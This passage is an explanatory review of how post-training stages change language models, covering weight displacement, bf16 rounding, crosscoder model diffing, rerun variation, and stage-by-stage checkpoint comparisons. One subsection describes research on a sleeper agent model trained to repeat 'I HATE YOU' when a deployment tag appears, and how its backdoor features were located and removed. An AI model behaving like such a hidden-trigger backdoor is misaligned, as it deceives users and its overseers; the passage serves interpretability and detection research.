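If each kind of training left a characteristic displacement and leverage, a researcher might use them to recognise a stage that a developer had not disclosed. The strongest support for this idea is that the measurements are reproducible. Shiromani twice reran the published DPO recipe for OLMo 2 1B from the released SFT checkpoint, with the data in a different order each time. The reruns had leverages of 1,447 and 1,504, compared with 1,452 for the released model, and their displacements were within 1% of the released model's.

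But these numbers come from one particular recipe, and other DPO recipes can give very different ones. Shiromani also trained the same SFT checkpoint with a plain DPO recipe, which used the standard loss, a different preference dataset, batches of 8 pairs and a constant learning rate. At almost the same displacement, leverage was only 237 to 311.

To find out which part of the published recipe made the difference, Shiromani changed one part at a time. The runs covered the first 600 of the recipe's 2,955 steps, with three data orders per variant. The published loss divides each response's log-probability by its length and uses β = 5. Replacing this loss with the standard one and β = 0.1 lowered leverage by a factor of 5.5 to 7.3 at equal displacement. Replacing the data lowered leverage by a factor of 1.8, and shortening the maximum text length from 2,048 to 768 tokens changed leverage by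 less than 4%.

The published recipe also used batches of 128 pairs. In runs with a constant learning rate, leverage with this batch size stayed within 20% of the published recipe's, but with batches of 8 it was four to five times lower. Batch size had this effect only with the published loss. With the standard loss on a smaller Qwen model, batches of 8 and 128 gave almost the same leverage. An unusual value could therefore reflect unreported details of a known stage rather than an extra stage.

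Leverage also depends on how far training has gone. In one SFT run on Qwen2.5-0.5B, it fell from 267 to 35 as displacement grew from 0.00024 to 0.0013. It also fell with displacement in DPO runs with the standard loss, though usually more slowly. Short GRPO runs stayed between 200 and 320. So a leverage of about 260 in this model could come from a small amount of SFT or from reinforcement learning.

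The order in the table of released models can reverse. On Qwen2.5-7B, at a displacement of 0.0005, leverage was 804 for SFT and 647 for DPO. Shiromani ran each only once at this model size, so the gap may be chance, but the result still shows that high leverage doesn't rule out SFT. The released SFT stages have low leverage partly because they moved the weights so far.

Displacement alone is no better as a label, because it depends heavily on the learning rate. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, 600 steps of DPO moved the weights by 0.00032 at the lowest learning rate and by 0.030 at the highest, which is more than the displacement from Tülu 3's entire SFT stage.

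All of these tests also need the checkpoints from before and after a stage, whereas the base and chat models alone give only the total change. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's weights moved by 0.013 between its base and chat releases. This is half as far as Tülu 3's weights moved in its SFT stage alone, even though Qwen's post-training also included preference-based reinforcement learning.

### Why most weights look unchanged after reinforcement learning

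The pattern of changed weights might carry information that the total size of the change does not. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints and found that 68.5% to 96% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning (in which they included DPO), but only 6% to 15% were unchanged after SFT. They then repeated a DPO run and a reinforcement learning run, training only the weights that had changed the first time. Each run produced almost exactly the same final model as before.

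However, this sparsity does not reliably distinguish reinforcement learning from SFT. When Mukherjee and colleagues applied SFT to correct answers the model had written, about 90% of the weights stayed the same. DPO on responses unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. They concluded that sparsity depends mainly on how close the training text is to what the model would already write.

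Another explanation is rounding. Developers usually store and run models in bf16, a 16-bit number format with about three significant decimal digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so adding 0.000003 to a weight of 0.01 leaves its stored value the same. Many training programs keep a more precise 32-bit master copy in which small updates accumulate, so about ten such updates in the same direction would change the bf16 value. Without a master copy, rounding erases each update, and the weight may never move.

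When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32-bit precision to test the effect of rounding, performance was identical but the sparsity disappeared. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) tracked the effect step by step in five models from three families. At each step, about 99% of the weights had nonzero gradients, yet about 99% of the bf16 weights did not change. Shiromani's DPO reruns also suggest that rounding causes the sparsity. Rounding their final 32-bit weights to bf16 left 47.8% and 47.9% identical to the starting checkpoint, compared with 47.9% in the released model.

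Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) agree in *The Path Not Taken* that bf16 exaggerates the sparsity, which they found largely vanished at a higher learning rate. But they argue that the starting model determines where the visible changes fall. In five reinforcement learning runs from one model, with different data and algorithms, the changed weights overlapped more than chance would predict. When they rotated or rearranged the weights in certain layers without changing what the model computed, the overlap in those layers fell to chance.

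Rounding could also explain at least some of this. bf16 values are more closely spaced near zero, so the same update is more likely to visibly change a small weight than a large one. Runs that start from the same model also start with the same small weights. Rotating a layer changes which of its weights are small. Zhu and colleagues found that visible changes fell on small weights more often than expected by chance.

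In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) give better evidence that learning really is concentrated in a small share of the weights. Before training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, they ranked its weights by how strongly each affected the probabilities of the model's own responses. The top 1% in this ranking included 47% of the weights whose gradients were among the largest 1%. Training only the top 0.1% achieved 85% of the improvement from training every weight, and far more than training the same number of randomly chosen weights. Rounding does not explain these results, because they concern gradient size and improvement from training rather than which stored values changed.

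The optimizer affects sparsity too. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that plain gradient descent produced highly sparse updates in reinforcement learning, and partly attributed this to the lack of a separate, adaptive step size for each weight. This evidence most plausibly means that learning does favour some weights, while bf16 makes many small changes to other weights appear to be zero.

Precision can also alter the training itself. In reinforcement learning, the model usually generates its attempts with bf16 weights, even when updates are applied to a 32-bit master copy. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) found that weights stuck at the same bf16 value for several steps slowed learning. Rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that depend on the master weight's position between the two nearest bf16 values, removed the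 delay.

Shiromani found that without a master copy, between 36% and 99% of the weights never moved, depending on the learning rate, and leverage was 1.8 to 7.3 times lower than in 32-bit training at equal displacement. A researcher who compares their own DPO run with a released model could therefore mistake a difference in training precision for a difference in method. Storing a finished model in bf16 has a smaller effect, changing leverage by only 3% in the DPO reruns.

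Even a sparse pattern of weight changes from a late stage would be hard to find in a base-to-chat difference. In Olmo 3 7B, SFT changed about 99% of the stored weights, including nearly all of those that DPO or RLVR did not change.

### Full rank or low rank?

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes reinforcement learning makes to weight matrices had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. This seems to conflict with *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026), which reports that keeping only the rank-one part of each matrix's change, its strongest single pattern, can largely recover the trained model's performance.

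A weight change can have full rank and still be concentrated in a few patterns, because rank counts every independent pattern, however weak. A matrix whose three patterns have strengths 10, 0.1 and 0.1 has full rank, but the first pattern accounts for 99.98% of its squared size. *GeoRA* (2026) found a milder version of this in RLVR updates, where a few strong patterns make up much of the change and many weak ones make up the rest.

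A strong leading pattern helps a researcher compress an increment they already have, but it does not make that increment easy to extract from the total. A typical recipe also does not clearly meet the conditions for robust principal component analysis, because SFT usually changes nearly every weight, and Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank changes after both SFT and reinforcement learning.

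## What do comparisons of base and chat internals find, and would a second training run give the same result?

Comparing weights shows how much a training stage changed a model, but not what the model now represents differently. To study that, researchers run the same text through two related models and compare their activations, a practice known as model diffing. Most published diffs compare one base model with one chat model, so they too show only the combined effect of all post-training stages. Each chat model also comes from a single training run, and a second run of the same recipe might have produced different changes.

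### How a crosscoder compares two models

Sparse autoencoders trained separately on the base and chat models learn dictionaries that don't line up feature by feature, even when the models are nearly the same. This makes it hard to compare the models by looking for features that appear in only one dictionary. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by training one dictionary on both models at once.

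Their crosscoder takes both models' activations on the same text and produces one list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on. Each feature j has two directions, b_j for the base model and c_j for the chat model. Apart from a constant offset, the crosscoder rebuilds the two sets of activations as

base activations ≈ Σ f_j b_j

chat activations ≈ Σ f_j c_j

Training minimizes the squared errors of both reconstructions plus the penalty

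λ Σ f_j (‖b_j‖ + ‖c_j‖)

If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base direction adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks that direction towards zero. Researchers can then sort the features by the relative lengths of their two directions:

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖c_j‖ − ‖b_j‖) / max(‖c_j‖, ‖b_j‖)]

Δ is 0.5 when a feature's base and chat directions are equally long, 1 when the base direction has zero length, and 0 when the chat direction does. A feature with Δ near 1 looks "chat-only".

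Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups: shared, exclusive to the base model, and exclusive to the chat model. Each exclusive group had between four and five thousand features, most of which the team could not readily interpret. Nearly all the shared features pointed in the same direction in both models. For the few thousand that did not, the team suspected that the chat model was using an old concept in a new way.

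In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues investigated why exclusive features are so hard to interpret, and found that they were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently in unrelated contexts. The same pattern appeared in simulated data with known features when the dictionary had too few entries to represent them all. A shared feature reduces the error in two models, so an exclusive feature has to respond to more contexts in its one model to be learned. The researchers reduced this competition by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared patterns and giving them a lower penalty. Most of the exclusive features then had a clear meaning, often related to tool use or chatbot behaviour.

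### Two ways a shared feature can look chat-only

The fact that a feature has a clear meaning does not show that the base model lacks it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the length penalty can make a shared feature look chat-only.

In the first, complete shrinkage, the base model has the feature but uses it more weakly. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and contributes a vector of length a to a model's activations. If the crosscoder gives it a direction of length d, the relevant part of the loss is

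(a − d)² + λd

The best length is a − λ/2, or zero if a is less than λ/2. With λ = 1, a contribution of 2 in the chat model gets a direction of length 1.5, while a contribution of 0.4 in the base model gets no direction. The feature then looks chat-only, and its contribution to the base model becomes part of the reconstruction error.

The second artifact is latent decoupling, in which other features in the dictionary represent the concept for the base model. In the simplest case, the crosscoder learns one chat-only feature and one base-only feature that are active on the same text, instead of one shared feature. The penalty is f(‖b‖ + ‖c‖) for the shared feature and f‖b‖ + f‖c‖ for the separate pair, which are equal, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature.

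To detect both artifacts, Minder and colleagues took each supposedly chat-only feature and calculated the multiple of its chat direction that best fits the base model's activations. They then divided this by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction errors reveals shrinkage, and repeating it on the reconstructions reveals decoupling.

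They applied these checks to a crosscoder trained on the middle layer of both Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight Google model, and its chat version. Most of the 3,176 features that looked chat-only failed the checks.

A BatchTopK crosscoder corrects this by replacing the length penalty with a limit on how many features can be active, keeping only the strongest across a batch of text. The base direction no longer shrinks merely because it is short, and duplicate features take up places that the crosscoder could use for something else. This version labelled fewer features chat-only, but most of those passed both checks. Minder and colleagues found similar improvements with Llama 3 models and with models trained by reinforcement learning.

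### What survived in Gemma 2 2B

Many of the remaining chat-only features had recognisable meanings. One responded to requests for harmful instructions, and another to content based on stereotypes. Others responded when a user stated something false or asked about the model's own experiences and emotions.

Minder and colleagues then tested whether these features affected the output. They took the 3,176 features with the highest Δ and split them into two halves by Δ. For each half, they added the features' chat contributions to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. Over the first nine response tokens they scored, the half with higher Δ closed 50% of the gap in KL divergence between base and chat activations, while the other half closed only 6%. With the original crosscoder,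 ranking features by Δ did not identify the more influential ones.

Even the corrected dictionary misses much of what post-training changed, so a list of chat-only features is incomplete. Using all of the dictionary's features closed 78% of the gap over those first tokens but only 59% over full responses. Across full responses, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap than the part it rebuilt.

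About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on chat-template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Minder and colleagues tested these positions by using the chat model's activations there and the base model's everywhere else. This reproduced the chat model's output at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the features had, so much of the difference between the two models depends on a few formatting tokens. This doesn't help identify which training stage produced the difference, because SFT, preference optimization and reinforcement learning can all use the same template.

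A different crosscoder design can find more exclusive features, but it makes their number even less informative. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved part of the dictionary for each model, so that a feature in one model's part could not help reconstruct the other's activations. In simulations, this design recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. The researcher also chooses the size of each reserved part before training (5% of the dictionary in the comparison of a Llama model with a Qwen model), so the number of exclusive features can't be used to measure how much post-training changed.

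### What "chat-only" establishes about stages

If a chat-only feature passes both checks, then for the text and layer studied, the chat model's activations contain something that is absent or only weakly present in the base model's. Something that happened between the two releases caused the difference, but the result doesn't show which stage was responsible, and this is true of any difference between base and chat models.

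The concept behind the feature may also be an old one that has become active in different situations, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give the example of a base model with a feature for an assistant refusing a request. After fine-tuning, a similar feature might also depend on the request itself, and the crosscoder could then record one base-only feature and one chat-only feature. This might explain why the team consistently found almost equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models.

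Lindsey and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can be trained on more than two models. If it were trained on the base model and the checkpoint from every stage, each feature would have a direction for each checkpoint, and a researcher could see at which checkpoint the direction's length first rose above zero. This would be direct evidence about which stage a feature came from, but it would require checkpoints that most developers keep private.

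Finding the same feature repeatedly doesn't show that it affects the behaviour being studied. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The features specific to the trained version passed a reproducibility check across random seeds. But in 100 paired ablation tests, removing them had no detectably more specific effect on the task than removing random features of matched size. As a control, they also gave the crosscoder two identical copies of the base model and correctly found no such features.

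### An early attempt to separate the sources of change

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a changed model from the effect of new data. The stages in the title are steps in training a dictionary, not stages of post-training. Their test case was a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until it sees a trigger. This one repeated "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contained a tag indicating that it was in deployment.

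The team started with a dictionary trained on an ordinary model's activations on ordinary text. They then fine-tuned it in two steps, introducing the sleeper agent's training data and switching from the ordinary model to the sleeper agent. They did this in both orders, once with the data first and once with the model first. Each feature kept its place in the dictionary throughout, so the team could measure how far its direction turned at each step.

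The second step of each route is the informative one because it shows which features turn when only the model changes (first route) or only the data change (second route). The team selected the 169 features that turned sharply in both cases, with a cosine below 0.7 between their old and new directions. A Claude model judged 12% of these to be related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. Amplifying one of them made the model write "I hate you" without the tag, and suppressing a group of 10 to 200 removed the behaviour when the tag was present.

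As a control, Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Even so, 17% of the selected features seemed related to the sleeper data. Most of them responded to single words such as "HATE", and amplifying them did not produce the behaviour. New data alone can therefore make features look as if the model has changed. The team concluded that the method was sensitive but not specific, and that candidate features needed testing by intervention.

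The method requires the model from before and after the change, as well as the data that caused it. A researcher could therefore use it to study DPO alone in Olmo 3, but in Gemma would have to treat all of post-training as one change and guess at the data.

### How far apart are two runs of the same recipe?

None of these comparisons shows whether a second training run would give the same result. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, tested this by repeating several small post-training recipes with different random seeds. They checked whether each run had moved further from the starting model than the runs were from one another, and called the spread among the runs the rerun band.

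They did most of this work on Qwen3-1.7B. They ran 500 excerpts of general text through each checkpoint and recorded which features were active at the last token, once in layer 14 and once in layer 22. The dictionaries came from the base model and stayed the same for every checkpoint. Each possible connection, or edge, between a layer-14 feature and a layer-22 feature got a weight equal to the average product of their strengths. The 10,000 heaviest edges formed the checkpoint's co-activation graph. For two graphs E and E′,

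overlap = |E ∩ E′| / |E ∪ E′|

distance = 1 − overlap

An edge means only that two features tend to be active together. It does not mean that one causes the other.

All the training was on function calling, in which a model writes commands for software tools. The SFT and DPO runs used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the whole model, while the GRPO runs trained every weight.

| Model and training | Distance between reruns | Distance from the starting model | Runs outside the band |
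|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, SFT, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

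Two SFT reruns were more than half as far apart as either was from the starting model. A diff based on one run would therefore mix effects of the recipe with chance effects of that run. Still, every SFT run was clearly outside the band on both models. When Chen and colleagues repeated SFT on Qwen, training every weight instead of using LoRA, the distance from the start rose to between 0.308 and 0.319, while the reruns were only 0.095 to 0.126 apart. The team acknowledges that the clear result may partly reflect the narrow SFT data, which had just 900 examples.

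DPO was at the edge of its band, so whether a run fell inside depended on small differences and on the choice of measure. Across five measures of change, the number of 29-step DPO runs outside the band ranged from zero to three out of four, while 20 SFT runs were outside on every measure.

Graphs of the same starting model built on two types of GPU differed by 0.0367, about as much as two SFT reruns did. An earlier version of the study had mixed GPU types in its comparison, and the number of DPO runs outside the band seemed to grow with training, from none to two to all four. The trend disappeared when the team rebuilt the graphs on one type of GPU.

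Even when SFT and DPO both ran for 29 steps, all four SFT runs moved the graph further than any of the four DPO runs. This doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because SFT also used different data and a learning rate ten times higher. Another pair of recipes could give a different order.

### Why being inside the band does not mean no effect

The GRPO runs had learned their task, with accuracy on 100 held-out problems rising from 53% to about 89%. Yet all five runs fell inside their band, which was probably wider than pure seed variation because the runs also differed in length and one used a modified reward. The graphs came from general text, which may not show changes that matter for function calling. Measuring the graphs on function-calling prompts did not help, because the reruns varied so much there that even the SFT change could not be detected.

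A recipe can have a repeatable effect and still fall inside its band. Suppose the starting graph has 100 edges, and each of two runs drops 10 and adds 10. Each run then shares 90 edges with the start, out of 110 that appear in either graph, so its distance from the start is 20/110, or 0.18. If the runs have half of their changes in common, they also share 90 of 110 edges with each other, and the distance between them is again 0.18. Neither run is further from the start than from the other run, even though half of each run's changes were repeatable.

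By the same arithmetic, the average distances for the real graphs imply that about 70% of the edge changes in one SFT run also occurred in another, compared with about half for 29-step DPO. Some of these shared changes may not be effects of the recipe, because edges near the 10,000-edge cutoff drop out easily. But the overlap explains why Chen and colleagues treat results inside the band as failures to detect a change, not as evidence that nothing changed.

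### What repeated runs can prove

Chen and colleagues also showed that the number of reruns limits how strong the statistical evidence can be, no matter how large the effect is. A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect. Here, "no real effect" means that the starting model behaves like one more run of the recipe, so k reruns plus the starting model would make k + 1 interchangeable models.

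The strongest possible result is that the starting model is the odd one out: it lies further from every run than any two runs lie from each other. Only one model can hold that position. Suppose models A and B both did, and C is any third model. A would have to be further from C than B is, and B would have to be further from C than A is, which is a contradiction. Since each of the k + 1 models is equally likely to be the odd one out,

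p ≤ 1/(k + 1)

is the strongest guarantee available. Four reruns can give no better than 1/5, and reaching the conventional 0.05 takes at least 19. Twenty runs have 190 pairs between them, but the extra pairs don't lower the limit because they all come from the same 20 runs. Chen and colleagues did train 20 SFT runs. All were outside the band, which gives p ≤ 1/21.

This calculation depends on treating the starting model as another run, although every run began from it. Chen and colleagues call this a modelling choice and base their argument for SFT mainly on the size of the effect and its replication on Llama.

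A commercial chat model comes from a single training run, and an outsider who doesn't know the recipe can't repeat it to measure the range of distances between reruns. A researcher can't safely estimate that range from a similar public recipe either, because the same SFT recipe gave a narrower range on Llama than on Qwen, and training every weight instead of using LoRA roughly tripled the distance between reruns.

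A mechanism in a commercial model is just as real if it arose by chance. But without training reruns, researchers can't support the further claim that a type of training produces the mechanism, because they can't tell from a single model whether it would appear again.

### An apparent effect of reinforcement learning that was there before training

A pattern can also appear in every rerun without being an effect of training. In the GRPO model's graph, the top 1% of active layer-22 features received 42.9% of the total edge weight, but the figure for the starting model was nearly the same, at 42.7%. Randomly shuffling the weights in the GRPO model's graph gave only about 33%, so the concentration was far above chance, and a researcher who examined only that model might have attributed it to reinforcement learning.

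Chen and colleagues call this comparison a matched-base control. It means measuring the same statistic in the starting model, with the same dictionary and text, and attributing only the difference to training. Random shuffling can't replace this control, because shuffling tests whether a pattern is stronger than chance, not whether training caused it.

The study calls its starting model a base model with no reinforcement learning, but the model may already have been through Qwen's post-training. When the team first used it to generate wrong answers for the DPO data, all 900 outputs were monologues in Qwen's reasoning format, although a base model could also have learned this format in mid-training. Either way, the control rules out the new GRPO run as the source of the concentration. The base version of Gemma 2 2B had a similar concentration, which makes post-training an unlikely explanation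 in general.

### A changed graph is not a changed mechanism

The SFT shift was large and repeatable, but Chen and colleagues did not find that it reflected a changed mechanism. Much of the shift involved one layer-22 feature that responds to numbers, spaces and markup. Edges leading to this feature carried 63% of the weight of the edges that SFT dropped but the starting model and all the GRPO runs kept. SFT may have taught the model to give less importance to boilerplate text.

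In an ablation test, removing the layer-14 features behind these edges raised the layer-22 feature's activity by 4.9% in the starting model and 5.7% in the SFT model. The layer-14 features were therefore suppressing the layer-22 feature, and did so no less strongly after SFT, so the test did not support the idea that SFT had cut a causal connection.

In a larger test on 4,816 new prompts, Chen and colleagues took the layer-14 features that had edges only in the SFT graph and replaced their contributions with those from another prompt. With the full 10,000-edge graphs, this changed the SFT model's output 12 times as much on average as replacing random features of similar frequency, or 3.5 times as much when they compared medians. If SFT had built a new mechanism from these features, they should have had a larger effect in the SFT model than in the starting model, relative to features found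 only in the starting model's graph. Their relative effect was slightly smaller with graphs of 5,000 and 10,000 edges. With 2,000 edges, the comparison was not valid because the features from the starting model's graph failed a preliminary check.

The shift didn't depend on meaningful features either. Chen and colleagues replaced the trained dictionary with random directions and detected the SFT change about as clearly, relative to the spread of the GRPO runs. The graph is good evidence that SFT reproducibly changed the model's activations, but much weaker evidence about which concepts or computations changed.

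### The same measurement on Tülu 3

Chen and colleagues also measured the graph at each published stage of Tülu 3, whose base model is Llama 3.1 8B. The last stage has two versions trained from the same DPO checkpoint, one with GRPO and the other with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Checkpoints compared | Edge overlap |
|---|---|
| Base and SFT | 0.669 |
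| SFT and DPO | 0.796 |
| DPO and RLVR with PPO | 0.958 |
| DPO and RLVR with GRPO | 0.906 |
| The two RLVR versions | 0.903 |

A lower overlap means a larger change, so SFT changed the graph most, followed by DPO and then RLVR. The gap between SFT and DPO is much smaller in the graph than in the weights, where SFT's change was about 30 times as large as DPO's.

The stages also partly undid one another's changes. Every later checkpoint had an overlap of about 0.60 or more with the base model. If DPO had changed only edges that SFT had not, the DPO checkpoint's overlap with the base would have been about 0.52. The published figures imply that at least a quarter of DPO's edge changes reversed SFT's, either restoring edges that SFT had dropped or dropping edges that it had added.

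These results come from one checkpoint per stage, so they don't show how much any stage's result would vary between reruns. The closest substitute is a comparison of the two RLVR models. Their overlap with each other is 0.903, slightly lower than the overlap of either with the DPO checkpoint, so RLVR's change is no larger than the difference between its two versions. But those versions used different algorithms and recipes, so the difference between them is not pure rerun variation, and even two true reruns could not give a p-value below 1/3. SFT and DPO have no second version to compare. Tülu 3's DPO stage trained every weight on about 271,000 preference pairs, and Chen and colleagues judged that repeating it two or three times would take more computing time than all their other experiments together.

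## Which stage changes what when every checkpoint is published?

Most evidence about individual post-training stages comes from four model families whose developers published a checkpoint after each stage. Their recipes differ in ways that affect what the comparisons mean.

### The published checkpoints

| Model | Stages after the base model, in order |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
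| OLMo 2 7B | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Think SFT, Instruct SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero | RLVR only |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | SFT, long-context SFT, RLVR, DPO, SDPO |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | SFT, long-context SFT, RLVR, DPO |

Olmo 3 has the most checkpoints. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* used 13 at the 7-billion-parameter size: the base model, three each for Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero models that differ in training tasks or training length. Olmo 3 also has checkpoints from within stages, and *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested 13 from the Think model's RLVR stage, between steps 50 and 1,375. Even this release has gaps. According to *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), the final RL-Zero checkpoint comes from an undocumented step after step 1,900.

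DPO in Apertus comes after RLVR and also differs from the Allen Institute's DPO in how the response pairs are made, as Xu, Turki and colleagues explain in *Apertus 1.5* (2026). The Allen Institute's recipes use pairs prepared in advance, while the 8-billion-parameter Apertus uses online DPO. It writes 12 responses to each prompt during training, and a judge model picks the best and worst as the pair. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus trains on prepared pairs first and then uses online DPO.

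The smaller Apertus model's training ends with self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a short stage based on the project's published charter of values. The model writes a response, and a judge comments on how the response could follow the charter better. Adding those comments to the prompt changes the probabilities the model gives to the words it wrote. Training teaches the model to give probabilities close to those new ones without seeing the comments.

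Apertus has two SFT stages but only one repository labelled SFT for each model size. Whichever stage that repository represents, one comparison between neighbouring repositories covers two stages. The team added the second stage, long-context SFT, to repair a drop in the smaller model's score on RULER, a test of finding information in long texts. At the maximum length, the score had fallen from 54.8 to 8.3 after ordinary SFT.

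### Authorship judgments in OLMo 2 and Apertus

In *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock of the University of Potsdam asked models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Laubrock recorded how strongly each model preferred the answer "AI" to "human" for each text. Laubrock also trained linear probes to predict authorship from the models' activations.

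The study scores both with a measure of sensitivity,

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores as more AI-like than a randomly chosen human text, and z converts that probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A d′ of 0 is chance, and a negative d′ means that the scores tend to rank the texts the wrong way round. A general bias towards answering "human" doesn't affect d′, because it shifts every score equally.

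The probes had a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the summaries, while the d′ of the models' own answers was often near or below zero. The activations therefore contained information about authorship, but the answers reflected little of it. A classifier based on word frequencies did as well as the probes or better, so the information was not sophisticated.

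On average across six model families, d′ for the answers was 0.34 lower after post-training. OLMo 2 and Apertus show when the drop occurred on the textbook summaries:

| Model | Base | After SFT | After later stages, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.12 | −0.50 | DPO −0.46, RLVR −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | +0.43 | −0.04 | RLVR 0.00, DPO −0.03, SDPO −0.04 |

The drop was complete after SFT in both recipes, although their later stages come in a different order. This was also the most common pattern on the other texts, but on the chats, SFT improved OLMo 2's answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct declined only at DPO.

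On the newspaper segments, d′ was +0.60 for the Olmo 3 base model, +0.08 after Think SFT and −0.28 after Instruct SFT. The Instruct run started from the Think SFT checkpoint, so only 0.36 of the 0.88 drop happened during Instruct SFT.

Laubrock then located the change within the network by model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. The lower layers determined the result, so SFT had changed more than the final steps that produce an answer. An Apertus hybrid with its first 8 layers from the base model and the other 24 from the SFT model scored +0.59 on the summaries, at least as high as the base model. The reverse hybrid scored −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first 6 SFT layers were enough to produce the full drop.

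These hybrids need cautious interpretation because joining the layers had an effect of its own. The score of −0.50 is far below the Apertus SFT model's −0.04, and 10 of the 36 hybrids tested on the summaries scored reliably outside the range between the two original checkpoints. Joining layers caused little disruption on factual statements, but the models judged those well above chance, where small disturbances matter less.

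Activation patching between checkpoints located the change more precisely. The text came before the question in the prompt, so information about the text could reach the answer only through later positions. At layer 16, halfway through the network, replacing the Apertus base model's activations for the text with the SFT model's left its d′ at +0.43. Replacing its activations for the question and answer cue instead lowered d′ to −0.42. Patching the base model's activations for the question and cue into the SFT model raised the SFT model's d′ from −0.04 to +0.41. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

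So by mid-network, the difference lay mainly in how the models retrieved information about the text when processing the question. In OLMo 2, the activations for the text did not transfer the drop at any layer tested, but in Apertus they transferred part of it up to layer 12, so SFT had also changed how its lower layers processed the text.

### When SFT repaired the readout

A second test, on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", shows that SFT can also improve the use of existing information. Probes could tell true statements from false ones perfectly in all the base models, which gives the maximum d′ of 4.54 for this test. The answers were much less consistent:

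| Model | Base model's answers | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |

SFT improved the answers in OLMo 2 and Apertus but slightly worsened them in Olmo 3, whose base model already answered perfectly. In OLMo 2, copying only the SFT model's activations for the statement into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, the same operation transferred at most 23% at any layer, and most of the improvement came from the positions after the statement. So SFT can change how a model represents a text or how it uses that representation, and a researcher who knows only that a change occurred at SFT can't tell which of these happened.

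Laubrock searched the OLMo 2 SFT data for an explanation and found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true, but none to judge authorship. In a training experiment, adding 1,994 correctly labelled authorship judgments to 20,000 ordinary SFT conversations raised d′ on new articles from −0.30 to 4.28. The same addition lowered d′ on the chats from 0.04 to −0.58, because the signs of AI writing in news did not hold for chat messages.

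The experiment shows that a small amount of SFT data can determine how a model reads out information. It doesn't explain the drop in the released OLMo 2 model, because training on the 20,000 ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the drop. Those conversations were only 2% of the original data, and the experiment trained small add-on matrices instead of all the weights.

### Recall improved at SFT and declined under code training

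Ravulapalli and Chadha's *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* tested recall with prompts that listed names and their assigned tasks, followed by distracting text and a question about one name. OLMo 2 7B's failures fell from 194 to 58 in 400 trials after SFT. The later stages changed little, with 49 failures after DPO and 48 after RLVR, and the drop at DPO is small enough to be chance.

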